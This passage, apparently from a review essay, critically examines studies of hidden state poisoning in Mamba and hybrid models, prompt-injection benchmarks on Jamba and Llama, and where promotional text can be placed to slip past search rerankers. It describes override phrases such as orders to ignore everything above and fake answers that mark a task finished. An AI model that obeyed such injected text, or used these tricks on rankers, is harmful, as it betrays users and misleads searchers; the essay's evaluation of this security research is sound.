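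The paper's headline figure is much larger, an average fall of 71% in Mamba's score. This is close to the fall in the prompts without protective instructions, where the clean score was 0.242. A 71% fall would leave about 0.07, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 62% to 53.5%. The loss is real, and it removed most of Mamba's advantage over chance, which was small to begin with. None of the pure Mamba models tested was a capable model that forgot most of its input, though a reader who saw only the 71% might picture one.

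In the prompts without protective instructions, Pythia's average score rose by two percentage points, from 0.033 to 0.053. The score for each prompt version is based on 240 answers and has a sampling error of about three points, so this rise is not evidence that the phrases help transformers.

Mamba's results also differ between runs, which is a reason for caution. In prompts that ended with a reminder to remember the source abstract, its clean accuracy was 63.8% in the main results and 59.2% in a later experiment, a gap almost as large as the smallest significant effect. The significant effects are still useful evidence because they pool four prompt versions and are all in the same direction.

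### Whether the order to forget matters

In the later experiment, Le Mercier and colleagues used a language model to propose 146 phrases for Mamba-2.8B, and excluded 38 whose scores the answer-parsing error had corrupted. The most harmful of the rest was a fake answer saying that the earlier content was unsafe and had been deleted, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. When they reversed its meaning, so that it said the content was safe and would be kept, it still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

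The order to forget therefore accounted for at most about two points, which is within sampling error. Most of the drop came from the fake answer's format. Interruption alone had little effect, since unrelated sentences about a lighthouse and an orchestra, with no answer label, caused a drop of about one point or less.

The derivation is consistent with this result, because the transition factors depend on how the tokens change the step size, and a harmless phrase could raise it as much as a hostile one. But the result could also come from Mamba-2.8B's training, which only taught it to continue text. In much of that text, an answer ends an exchange and whatever follows is about something new. A model that has learned this pattern, whether Mamba or a transformer, might treat the first abstract as no longer relevant, or continue with something other than "true" or "false".

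The two explanations can overlap in Mamba, because a model that has learned to drop a finished topic would probably do so by raising its step sizes. Recording the transition factors would help to tell the explanations apart. If the factors in the channels that hold the abstract are much lower for the tokens of a fake answer than for those of the lighthouse sentence, the phrase speeds up forgetting. If the factors are similar, the facts may still be in the state but unused.

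### Mamba-2

Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, divides its state into groups called heads and applies a single transition factor to each head. One very low factor clears every component in a head, whereas components of the original Mamba can fade at different rates. But the attacker has to produce low factors in many heads. The original Mamba poses a similar obstacle because each channel has its own step size, though Le Mercier and colleagues present this as a difference between the models. The derivation applies to both models with the same formula for L.

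The seven standard phrases had mixed effects on a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its clean score was only 0.117, an accuracy of about 56%. Three phrases lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, and three others raised it. The largest change was an increase to 0.267, from a phrase that warned of spam and ordered the model to ignore everything above it. This gain of 7.5 accuracy points was about as large as Mamba's biggest losses. Such a large gain from a phrase meant to lower the score suggests that an inserted phrase can affect a weak model's answers in ways that have little to do with memory.

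A search guided by a language model then tried 95 phrases and found 37 that reduced the score to zero, all in the form of a fake answer. The search chose phrases by their scores on the same benchmark, so it would have favored some lucky results, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 37 had the same form. Here too, the content mattered less than the form. A fake answer that was just a remark about the weather scored 0.017.

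Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that Mamba-2 is vulnerable to hidden state poisoning, and their experiment does show that certain phrases can reduce its accuracy to chance. They call this "total collapse", which is a strong term for a loss of six to ten accuracy points, and they did not test whether the hidden state had lost the abstract.

### Where in the network the damage occurs

Overwriting the first block's state did not reliably ruin the answers, so Le Mercier and colleagues looked for a second step deeper in Mamba-2.8B. They measured the norm, or overall size, of each block's output at the token just after the phrase, then compared these norms with the benchmark scores for the clean prompt and the seven phrases.

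The correlation was strongest in blocks 28 to 37, where larger norms went with lower scores. At block 29 it was −0.97. The norm there was 9.49 for the clean prompt and between 9.80 and 12.06 for prompts that included a phrase.

They propose a two-stage process. The phrase first saturates the hidden state of the first block, so the new tokens displace the old text. Blocks 28 to 37 then amplify the disturbance. Earlier work on Mamba gives some reason to expect disruption in the middle of the network. Sharma and colleagues traced factual associations to the middle layers, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that late layers retrieve information that earlier layers must first have properly organised. On this account, the phrase disrupts facts as the model is preparing them for retrieval, and the late layers cannot repair them. This would also explain why sequences optimised only for the first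 block did so little harm.

The account is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across eight conditions, in a band of blocks singled out after the results were seen. It also depends on a faulty score, because the phrase with the largest norm at block 29 got its zero from the answer-parsing error. With that zero included, the original scores for prompts with the reminder give the reported correlation of −0.97. Leaving the phrase out gives −0.94, which is still strong. But if its true score were 0.2, which is possible for a phrase that does little harm, the correlation would weaken to about −0.46.

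Some other blocks in the band fit the account less well. At block 32, the plain order to disregard instructions raised the norm from 12.67 to 15.32 without a significant loss of accuracy. The fake answer that called the text dangerous lowered accuracy by seven points but raised the norm slightly less, to 15.23. The norm in this block may rise mainly because an unusual phrase has just appeared.

A causal test would change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its answers. Researchers ran a test of this kind on Falcon Mamba's slow channels. For hidden state poisoning, one could save the state of each block just before the phrase and restore it just after. If restoring the states of blocks 28 to 37 brought accuracy back and restoring ten other blocks did not, the second stage would have much better support. Scaling the outputs of those blocks back to their usual size would test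 whether the amplification causes the harm.

### The floor effect and the missing comparison

Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to recurrence because the phrases lowered Mamba's accuracy but not Pythia's. However, Pythia's steady score is not evidence of resistance, because its accuracy was already close to chance (a floor effect). Without protective instructions, Pythia answered 51.7% of the clean questions correctly. A phrase that erased every trace of the abstract would have lowered that score by less than two points, too few to detect with 240 answers. Mamba's average clean accuracy was 61.5%, so it could fall more than 11 points before reaching chance.

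Le Mercier and colleagues defend their choice of untuned models by arguing that it isolates the effect of architecture from that of instruction training. This is a reasonable design choice, but it cannot make up for a baseline near chance. They also stress that Mamba's accuracy fell while Pythia's rose, but this contrast is weak because Pythia gained only one point. They acknowledge that higher clean scores for Mamba and Mamba-2 would make the demonstration more convincing.

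Their better reply is SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of nearly the same size trained to follow instructions. It resisted the sequence with the end-of-document marker, which is possible only for a model that starts above chance, so the floor effect doesn't explain the result. SmolLM3 shows that a small transformer can withstand at least one attack of this kind.

Comparing SmolLM3 with Mamba-2.8B cannot show that architecture is what protects SmolLM3, because the two models also differ in training. Instruction training teaches a model to tell the parts of a conversation apart and to answer in the requested form, which should help against fake answers whether or not the model is recurrent. Jamba, a large tuned hybrid of state space and attention layers, also kept nearly perfect scores under the ordinary phrases, as one would expect if training, attention or overall capability gave the protection.

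Le Mercier and colleagues did not test a pure Mamba model with instruction training and a clean score close to SmolLM3's. Llamba-3B may be a candidate. *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws*, an entry from Promptfoo, a company that sells security tests for language models, describes it as a distilled model, meaning that it learned by imitating another model. The entry reports that Llamba-3B and base Mamba models resisted injected instructions less well than Llama-3.2, a transformer. This does not confirm hidden state poisoning, because obeying a hostile instruction is different from losing an earlier fact, but it suggests that a closer comparison on RoBench-25 may be possible.

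A simpler experiment could test the same models with fewer distracting abstracts. RoBench-25 allows zero to six, and Pythia might score well above chance with only one or two. If the same phrases then lowered Mamba's accuracy but not Pythia's, the floor effect could no longer explain the difference. Instruction training couldn't explain it either, because neither model has had any.

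## Hybrid models that mix state space and attention layers

The main evidence for hidden state poisoning comes from small Mamba models that answered little better than chance even without an attack. Most large deployed systems with state space layers are hybrids, language models that also have attention layers. The attack may matter little in practice if attention can recover what a phrase has erased from the hidden state. Otherwise, companies may already be selling vulnerable models.

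### Hybrids in use in late 2026

NVIDIA describes its Nemotron 3 models as hybrids of Mamba and transformer layers that accept inputs of up to a million tokens. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. The company recommends it for work such as customer service automation and IT security, where outsiders supply some of the text. NVIDIA released a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in October 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, attributes part of its speed to a new architecture but does not specify the layer types.

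*IBM Granite 4.0*, by Soule and Bergmann, lists three hybrids from IBM, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They are available on IBM's platform and through services such as Hugging Face. According to IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, most of their layers are Mamba-2 layers, with an occasional attention layer. The Jamba family, from AI21 Labs, has models of up to 398 billion parameters, and seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers.

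Developers mix the two layer types mainly to save memory, since only the attention layers store vectors for every token. If only one layer in eight uses attention, the model stores about an eighth as many vectors as one that uses attention in every layer. IBM reports memory savings of up to 70%. Developers therefore have a reason to use few attention layers, even if those layers protect the model from losing early text.

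### How attention could recover lost text

A phrase could clear the hidden state of every Mamba layer in a hybrid model without erasing the vectors that the attention layers stored for the earlier text. When the model reaches a question about that text, an attention layer can compare the question with the stored vectors and copy the relevant content to the current position. Residual connections then carry that content past the remaining Mamba layers.

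Suppose an attention head scores the relevant token 10 points higher than each of 1,999 other tokens. The relevant token's weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1,999), or 0.92. Adding a hostile phrase of five tokens with ordinary scores barely changes this weight, however much the phrase erases from the Mamba layers' state. But if the five tokens score as highly as the relevant one, the relevant token's weight falls to 0.16. The phrase may also disturb the Mamba layers that help form the query. If that cuts the relevant token's advantage from 10 points to 5, its weight falls to 0.07.

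Hybrids seem to depend on attention for retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled the attention layers of three hybrids, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and better prompts did not help. With just 15% of the attention heads kept, retrieval was near-perfect, but the models retained only 84% of their performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

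Michalak and Abreu describe this as complete separation between the two kinds of layer, but the loss on MMLU suggests that attention does more than retrieve. The models also had attention throughout training, so their recurrent layers had little need to learn retrieval. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, can recall facts from short lists, so the result reflects how these hybrids divide the work between their layers rather than what state space layers can do.

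Hybrids may need very few attention heads for retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) converted trained transformers into hybrids by keeping the heads most important for retrieval and training recurrent heads to imitate the rest. Bick, Xing and Gu chose which heads to keep by disabling heads and measuring the effect on an artificial retrieval task. In a model with a billion parameters, keeping ten heads, or 2% of the total, recovered over 95% of the original model's performance on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval. With those heads in place, shrinking the recurrent state to an eighth of its size did limited harm.

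The number of attention layers in a hybrid is a poor guide to how well it can recover text its hidden state has lost. A few good retrieval heads may recover more than many ordinary ones. But if retrieval depends on a few heads, an attacker could stop most of it with a phrase that draws their attention away from the relevant tokens, without changing the hidden state.

Fine-tuning can also weaken this protection. According to *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning a hybrid on chain-of-thought examples, which spell out reasoning step by step, can break its recall over long distances. The proposed repair restores weights in selected attention layers. To find the important layers in a pure attention model, the researchers set the query and key weights to zero in one layer at a time. This makes the layer average all available tokens evenly, and the drop in retrieval accuracy shows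 how much the model relied on that layer. A hybrid that withstands an attack at release may therefore need retesting after a customer fine-tunes it.

### Jamba and Nemotron on RoBench-25

Le Mercier and colleagues ran RoBench-25, their test of true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts, on Jamba-1.7-Mini, an instruction-tuned model with 52 billion parameters. None of the seven plain-language phrases harmed its performance. Its skill score was 0.992 or 1.000 with every phrase and every version of the prompt, or at most one wrong answer in 240. Unlike Pythia, Jamba scored high enough for a large drop to be visible, so the result is good evidence that it could still use the abstract.

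This result is much weaker evidence that the phrases left Jamba's hidden state intact. If Jamba retrieves facts only through attention, a phrase could overwrite the state of every Mamba layer without changing the score. The questions also make retrieval easy because they name the method that the abstract describes, so attention can match the words. The prompts were short enough for Mamba-2.8B and Pythia, whereas Jamba can handle 256,000 tokens and the benchmark allows prompts of about 32,000. The phrases might do more harm in a long prompt, where attention has many more tokens to choose from.

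The second hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters, 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Le Mercier and colleagues restricted its output to "true" or "false" so that it could not reason before answering. Its clean score was 0.892. It scored between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the phrases, and 0.683 with the seventh. With that phrase, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 84.2%, a loss of 25 correct answers out of 240. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for its being the worst of seven.

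The harmful phrase is the spam warning with an order to ignore everything above it. Its score of zero on Mamba-2.8B came from the answer-parsing error. That error caused almost every affected answer to be marked wrong, so it probably doesn't explain Nemotron's 84% accuracy, though checking Nemotron's stored answers would confirm whether it does.

Memory loss is a doubtful explanation as well. If the phrase worked by overwriting Mamba-2 states, it should hurt the pure Mamba-2 model more than the hybrid, because the pure model has no attention layers to recover lost text. Instead, the same phrase raised the pure model's score. Nemotron's instruction training is a simpler explanation. A model trained to follow instructions, including a transformer, may sometimes follow this one and disregard the abstract.

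Nemotron's other scores are also a reason for caution. The model gave 13 wrong answers on the clean prompts, but none in its best result with an inserted phrase. Inserted text can evidently raise this model's accuracy by more than five points, so not every change in accuracy after a phrase reflects a change in memory.

### The end-of-text marker

One sequence, the 12-token string with the end-of-text marker from the search on Mamba-2.8B, did reduce Jamba's score from nearly perfect to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, both instruction-tuned transformers, resisted it, as did SmolLM3-3B. Nemotron scored 0.958 with the marker.

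The paper's abstract presents Jamba's collapse as a failure that pure transformers did not share. This is too strong, because the string also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero, though Pythia's score was already low. Le Mercier and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they describe a mixed failure that probably has causes besides the hidden state and cite earlier work in which special tokens disrupted attention.

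The end-of-text marker is a more likely cause than the overwriting of Jamba's state. The search chose the other tokens for their effect on the first block of Mamba-2.8B, so there is little reason to expect the same effect in Jamba, which has different weights. Developers often put an end-of-text marker between unrelated documents in training data, so a model can learn that text before the marker doesn't help predict the text after it. Attention layers can learn this as easily as Mamba layers.

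The transformers that resisted may not have faced an equivalent test. Models differ in which strings they treat as special, and the Llama 3 models use a different end-of-text marker, so a string that ends a document for Jamba may be ordinary text to Llama. A fairer comparison would test each model with its own marker, with and without the rest of the sequence. Applications can strip special markers from outside text, so a weakness to these markers would be easier to remove than one in the recurrent layers.

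### The prompt-injection test

Le Mercier and colleagues used Open-Prompt-Injections, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, for evidence that doesn't depend on special markers. The model has to perform a task, such as deciding whether a message is spam, but the data contain an instruction to perform a different one. The attack success value measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's output performs the attacker's task. It differs slightly from an attack success rate, because a model that obeys the attacker but gets the task wrong does not raise the value.

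The test covered three of the benchmark's seven datasets: sentiment analysis, spam detection and a task about duplicate sentences. The simplest attack inserts the injected instruction with nothing before it. Others precede it with escape characters such as line breaks, an order to ignore earlier instructions, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. The last attack combines all of these and resembles the phrases from RoBench-25.

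| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Order to ignore | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined text multiplied the attack success value by 1.516 on Jamba and by 1.265 on the smaller Llama model, but reduced it by about 40% on the larger Llama model. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that phrases of this kind strengthen prompt injection against Jamba by corrupting its hidden state, and call the result "clean, SSM-specific evidence".

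The idea is plausible, even though Jamba did well on RoBench-25. A question about an abstract repeats some of the abstract's words, which helps attention find it. In the injection test, the model has to retain the original instruction, and later text in the prompt may not refer back to it. A hybrid might keep its current task partly in the hidden state, and a phrase that cleared the state would then favour whatever instruction came next.

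### Whether the effect is specific to state space layers

The figures do not support the word "specific", because the combined text also made attacks more successful on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no hidden state to poison. The rise was 0.107, compared with 0.253 on Jamba.

The results for the separate components are even harder to reconcile with the claim. A fake answer alone multiplied the attack success value by 1.455 on Jamba and by 1.463 on Llama-3.3-70B. Escape characters alone multiplied it by 1.153 on Jamba and by 1.426 on the 70B model. These ratios somewhat understate Jamba's sensitivity, because its value started at 0.490 and could at most double, while the 70B model's could more than triple. In absolute terms, the fake answer added 0.223 on Jamba and 0.126 on the 70B model. Jamba may well be more sensitive, but a large transformer clearly responds to the same trick.

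Only the command to ignore earlier instructions made the 70B model safer. By itself it cut the value from 0.272 to 0.142, and the combined text, which includes the same command, had almost the same effect. Such a command is a common sign of an attack, and a model with suitable training may be more likely to resist the attack when the command appears. Jamba may have had less training of this kind. It was also the easiest of the three models to attack with no added text, which again suggests a general difference in how well the models resist injected instructions.

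Le Mercier and colleagues explain the 70B model's fall differently. They compare it with RoBench-25, where the phrases lowered Mamba's score and slightly raised Pythia's. For Pythia, they suggest that distracting text can reduce a transformer's miscalibration, a mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If this also explained the 70B result, the value should have fallen on Llama-3.1-8B too, but it rose. The explanation also doesn't account for why two of the three components made attacks on the 70B model more successful. Pythia's rise, in the prompts without protective instructions, was within sampling error, so there may be no shared pattern.

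The reversal is uncertain. The 70B model's value fell by 0.107, but its standard deviation was 0.179 without added text and 0.174 with the combined text, so the fall could be noise unless each average covers many runs. Jamba's rise is less likely to be noise because it is larger than both of Jamba's standard deviations, 0.117 and 0.165.

Even a real rise in attack success on Jamba would not show that the model had forgotten its original instruction, because the metric only records whether the model did the attacker's task. A model can remember its original instruction and still follow a newer one. Asking Jamba to state its original task after the phrase would help distinguish this from forgetting. If it could state the task but did the attacker's instead, the problem would be that it followed the newer instruction despite remembering the original.

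### A matched pair of models

The evidence lacks a comparison between a hybrid and a transformer of the same size and with the same training, including safety training. Jamba and the Llama models come from different companies and differ in both size and training, so Jamba's larger rise may not be due to its Mamba layers.

Soule and Bergmann list two Granite 4.0 models with 3 billion parameters each, a hybrid called H-Micro and an ordinary transformer called Micro, which is meant for platforms that do not yet support hybrids. If IBM trained them in the same way, running both on the injection benchmark would be a far better test than comparing Jamba with Llama. If a fake answer raised the attack success value much more on H-Micro than on Micro, that would be evidence for hidden state poisoning, especially if the two models were about equally easy to attack without it.

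Researchers could use the distillation method of Bick and colleagues to turn one transformer into several hybrids, each with fewer attention heads than the last, and test them all on the same phrases. If recurrent layers cause the weakness, it should grow as the number of attention heads falls. The hybrids would have had extra training that the original transformer lacked, so comparing them with each other would be more informative than comparing them with the transformer.

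### Independent evidence from 2026

Most of the 2026 work on hybrids outside Le Mercier's group measures retrieval under ordinary conditions. One exception is *SpectralGuard*, by the independent researcher Bonetto (2026), which studies attacks that search for inputs with low transition factors. In Mamba models, the attack reduced the largest factor from 0.98 to 0.32, so old content falls to 1% of its original size in five tokens instead of 228. The reported accuracy losses were 42 to 53 percentage points across tests of recall, long-document questions, mathematics and code, far more than Mamba-2.8B lost to plain phrases on RoBench-25.

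Bonetto also reports that a monitor for low transition factors works on Zamba2, a hybrid. This suggests that an attacker can disturb a hybrid's recurrent layers in a recognisable way. But the model may still have the facts it needs when the factors are low, because its attention layers still hold vectors for the earlier text. Measuring the factors and the answers on the same attacked prompts, first with attention intact and then with it disabled, would show how much the attention layers recover.

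## Where promotional text is placed in a document ranked by a search model

The attacks on images and hidden states work best where the altered tokens have a large effect. In search, by contrast, an attacker who adds an advertisement to a popular page may want people to read it but want the page's score to change as little as possible. Positional bias helps the attacker if the search model gives little weight to some part of the page.

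### How search models score a document

Search engines commonly work in two stages. A fast method selects perhaps a hundred candidates from millions of documents, and a slower model, called a reranker, puts them in order. The traditional fast method is BM25, which counts how often the query's words occur in each document. Each query word adds

idf × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

to the score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs, L is the document's length divided by the average length, idf is larger for rarer words, and k and b are constants. Suppose a 58-word passage of average length contains a query word twice. With the common settings of 1.2 for k and 0.75 for b, adding a 13-word advertisement without that word lowers the word's contribution by 6%. The formula ignores position, so the loss is the same wherever the advertisement goes.

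Neural ranking models score documents with a trained network, usually a transformer. Contriever, a dense retriever, encodes the query and the document as one vector each and compares the two. ColBERT keeps a vector for every token, matches each query token with the most similar document token and adds up the similarities. monoT5, a cross-encoder, processes the query and document together, and its score is the probability that it labels the document's relevance "true" rather than "false". In all three, a token's vector depends on its position and the text around it, so the same sentence can affect a document's score differently depending on where it is placed.

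### The promotional-text experiment

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, tested these three models and BM25 on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million short passages. They used 43 queries with human relevance judgments. For each query, they took BM25's top 100 passages and added one promotional sentence to each, at the start, in the middle or at the end. They also placed it directly before or after the sentence most similar to the query.

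The sentences promoted a vodka, Honda motorcycles, the Macbook, Russia or the Czech Republic. Some came from edits that Wikipedia had rejected as promotional, and these stayed the same from passage to passage. For the rest, Llama-2 or GPT-3.5 wrote a new sentence for each passage, using terms from that passage. Some of these were plausible, such as one that recommended Honda motorcycles for exploring the Isle of Man. Others were absurd, such as one that listed the motorcycles as having 520 calories per serving.

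Parry and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. For the mean rank shift, they replaced one passage in the list of 100 with its altered version, ranked the list again and counted how many places the passage had lost. The ABNIRML score is an average over pairs of original and altered passages, where a pair counts as +1 if the original scores higher and −1 if the altered version does. A score of 0.6 means that the original scored higher in 80% of pairs, if there were no ties.

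The table gives the average number of places lost.

| Model | Fixed sentence at start | Fixed sentence at end | Llama-2 sentence at start | Llama-2 sentence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| ColBERT | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| monoT5 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Contriever | 12.3 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

Moving the fixed sentence from the start of the passage to the end cut the loss by about two thirds in all three neural models. Tailoring the sentence to the passage reduced the loss further, except at the start for ColBERT. Sentences written by GPT-3.5 gave similar results.

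Adding promotional text lowered a passage's rank the most under BM25. This is a sign of robustness, because the text made the passage longer without making it more useful. BM25 was still vulnerable to tailored sentences, which probably repeated some of the query's words, but no position in the passage gave the attacker an advantage.

Parry and colleagues claim in their abstract that promotional text can go into a document "without adversely affecting its position". This is too strong, since every type of promotional sentence lowered the document's rank on average, even when placed at the end. They acknowledge that they could not yet improve a document's rank this way. The average also doesn't show the effect near the top of the list, where losing two places matters far more to a page's owner than it does near the bottom.

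### Why text at the end costs less

Parry and colleagues propose an effect they call attention bleed-through, in which a relevant sentence makes the text after it seem more relevant too. In support, they found that inserting a fixed sentence directly before the sentence most similar to the query lowered passages by 9.3 places in monoT5's ranking, compared with 5.6 places when it was inserted directly after.

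A general preference for early text could produce the same result. In a short passage, text placed before the key sentence is often close to the start, and it also pushes the key sentence back. Bleed-through alone also doesn't explain why the effect would work in only one direction, since the encoders in these models let each token draw on the text on both sides.

The paper suggests that text at the end has little effect on Contriever because it is far from the class token at the start. But Contriever averages the vectors of all its tokens, as Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. Training data may explain the bias better. The Contriever and monoT5 versions in the study were both trained on MS MARCO, and the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the dataset's skew towards early answers could cause this bias.

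Parry and colleagues also added text from other passages that people had judged relevant to the query. This raised monoT5's ranking of a passage by 18.1 places on average when the text was added at the start, and by 15.9 when it was added at the end. Early text therefore had more effect on rank whether it helped or harmed. However, additions at the start were less likely to improve a passage's rank. Assuming no ties, the altered version ranked above the original about 72% of the time with the addition at the start and 83% with it at the end.

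### An attack that does not depend on the query

Many earlier attacks on search models changed a document's words to raise its score for a particular query, but these changes may not help with other queries that lead people to the same page. The promotional attack is query-agnostic, meaning the attacker chooses the promotional sentence without knowing the query. A program could add advertisements to every page of a website without knowing what people will search for or having access to the search model. This attack is more general than one tuned to a single query because it exploits how the model treats a position in any document.

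An attacker must know the query to place the promotional sentence next to the sentence most similar to it, so this version of the attack is only partly query-agnostic. An attacker loses little by avoiding this placement. With promotional sentences from Llama-2, passages ranked by monoT5 fell 2.9 places when the promotion followed the most similar sentence and 1.6 places when it was at the end.

### The mitigation and its cost

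Parry and colleagues tried to detect the promotion with a separate classifier, which avoids retraining the search model. They trained the classifier on text labelled for propaganda techniques, because they had no labelled collection of promotional passages. The final score is

α × relevance + (1 − α) × cleanness,

where cleanness is 1 minus the estimated probability of promotion. The classifier examines a document in overlapping windows, so that a long stretch of ordinary text doesn't hide one promotional sentence. As printed, the formula uses the cleanest window, which would let a single innocent sentence excuse the whole document. This is probably a slip, since using the least clean window would fit the purpose.

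When promotional text came directly after the key sentence, the classifier caught 14% of fixed sentences when it checked whole passages and 96% when it checked windows. For sentences written by GPT-3.5, the share rose only from 23% to 49%.

The classifier also improved the rankings. Parry and colleagues mixed the 100 original passages for each query with their altered copies and measured nDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten results from 0 to 1. When GPT-3.5's sentences were placed at the end, the classifier raised monoT5's score from 0.51 to 0.61 and moved the promotional passages well down the list. The researchers used the value of α that gave the best nDCG@10, apparently on the same queries, so the gain may be smaller on others.

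One drawback is that the first relevant result can move down. For monoT5, the average reciprocal rank of that result (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) fell from 0.815 to 0.780, which was not statistically significant. A drop of 0.072 with Llama-2's sentences in the middle was significant. For Contriever, the average rose.

False alarms could be a larger problem, though Parry and colleagues expect few of them because the classifier's precision on GPT-3.5's sentences was about 0.86, meaning 86% of the passages it flagged contained promotion. Half of the test passages contained promotion, so this precision implies that the classifier flagged about 8% of clean passages. If only one passage in a hundred contained such promotion, about 94% of flagged passages would be clean. The classifier lowers a passage's score instead of removing the passage, which limits the harm, but honest pages with persuasive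 language could still rank lower.

### Added text in newer models

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) ran a related test on five embedding models (also called dense retrievers), four rerankers and two language models that rate relevance from 0 to 3. They inserted a random, unrelated sentence into a copy of each model's top-scoring passage for a query, then added the copy to the collection or candidate list. The table shows how often the altered copy ranked in the top five for the search models and how often it received the top rating from GPT-4o.

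| Model | Sentence at start | Sentence at end |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (embedding model) | 34% | 60% |
| E5-base, fine-tuned (embedding model) | 66% | 84% |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 57% | 97% |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 74% | 97% |
| GPT-4o (relevance judge) | 53% | 31% |

For the embedding models and rerankers, placing the sentence at the end again worked better for the attacker than placing it at the start. The altered copy sometimes ranked first, ahead of the unaltered passage. With fine-tuned E5, this happened in 23% of cases when the sentence was at the end. So unrelated text can sometimes improve a passage's score, even though it lowered scores on average in the earlier study.

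For GPT-4o, the start was the better place for promotional text. Recency bias could explain this, because an unrelated sentence would do more harm at the end if the model gave more weight to what it read last. A system that uses an embedding model to find passages and a language model to judge them may be vulnerable in a different part of the text at each stage.

MS MARCO passages average about 58 words, so in both studies the added sentence could make up a fifth or more of the resulting text. On a long web page, one sentence would be a much smaller share, and how the search model handles long documents would matter more.

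### Bias towards early answers in retrievers and rerankers

Most other recent studies change the position of the answer instead of adding unrelated text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) used questions about the beginning, middle or end of passages of 500 to 1,024 words. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 2022 model ColBERTv2 scored 88.7 for answers at the beginning and 64.3 for those at the end. The score of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 86.1 to 82.1. The scores of BM25 and three cross-encoder rerankers changed by less than one point.

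The rerankers' steady scores can be consistent with their sensitivity to added text because the two tests measure different things. A cross-encoder can recognise an answer anywhere in a passage and still penalise the passage less for an irrelevant sentence at the end. If only one candidate contains the answer, it can stay first even when its score falls. The studies also used different rerankers. Adding a reranker may therefore help a search engine find answers that appear late in a passage without protecting it against promotional text.

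In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten embedding models in ten languages and separated the effect of position from that of document length. Their position sensitivity index is 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across 20 positions in the document, so a model whose scores range from 0.36 to 0.6 has an index of 0.4. The average index rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those near 2,048. Chance variation raises any index that compares the best and worst of 20 scores, but it is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

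Most of the ten models favoured early text, but their sensitivity to position varied widely. For the longest documents, the sensitivity index was 0.18 for inf-retriever-v1, 0.34 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.81 for NV-Embed-v2. NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text, although it had shown little bias on the shorter English passages in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. An attacker who assumes that an advertisement always lowers a document's ranking least when placed at the end would be wrong about this model. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between sensitivity and model size, type of attention or readout.

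The weakness therefore persists in current embedding models, to varying degrees. Standard tests may help preserve it, because a developer who chooses a model by its average score could choose the more biased one. Across three common search benchmarks, Yu and colleagues' eight models averaged 0.393 when trained on early answers and 0.345 when trained on an even mixture. Two of the benchmarks have most of their answers near the beginning. On the third, where answers are more spread out, the even mixture did better.

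Positional bias can also add to other weaknesses. Fayyaz and colleagues built documents that lacked the answer but combined several features that retrievers favour, such as brevity and early, repeated mentions of the query's subject. Even the best models preferred the document with the answer to these less than 10% of the time. The test does not show how much of this effect was due to position.

### The order of candidates in a list

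Some language-model rerankers process all the candidates in one prompt and output a ranking, which biases them towards candidates in certain positions. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models favour passages near the top and attributes this to position encoding and skewed training data. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found that shuffling the same candidates could change which of two items a model preferred.

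An outsider usually cannot choose a page's place in the list given to the next-stage model, but the first-stage search model often sets that order. An advertisement that lowers a page's rank only slightly at the first stage could therefore also help it at the next. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) gives some support for this in product search. Review-style promotional text got a product ranked first more than 70% of the time when the product started at the top of the list, but less often when it started further down.

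### State space rerankers

Neither promotional-text study included a state space model, though *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) finds that rerankers based on Mamba, one such model, can match transformers of similar size. If a Mamba reranker processes the document last and takes its score from the final token, recency bias should make an advertisement at the end hurt the document's ranking more than one at the start, the reverse of the pattern in monoT5. Repeating Parry and colleagues' experiment on a Mamba reranker and a transformer, both trained on the same queries, would test this.

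## Where hidden instructions are placed in a prompt

A hidden instruction has to make a language model act on it, so it should do best where the model gives text the most weight. The injection tests on Jamba varied the wording of the attack, but other researchers have moved the same text around the prompt and compared the results.

### Position effects without an attacker

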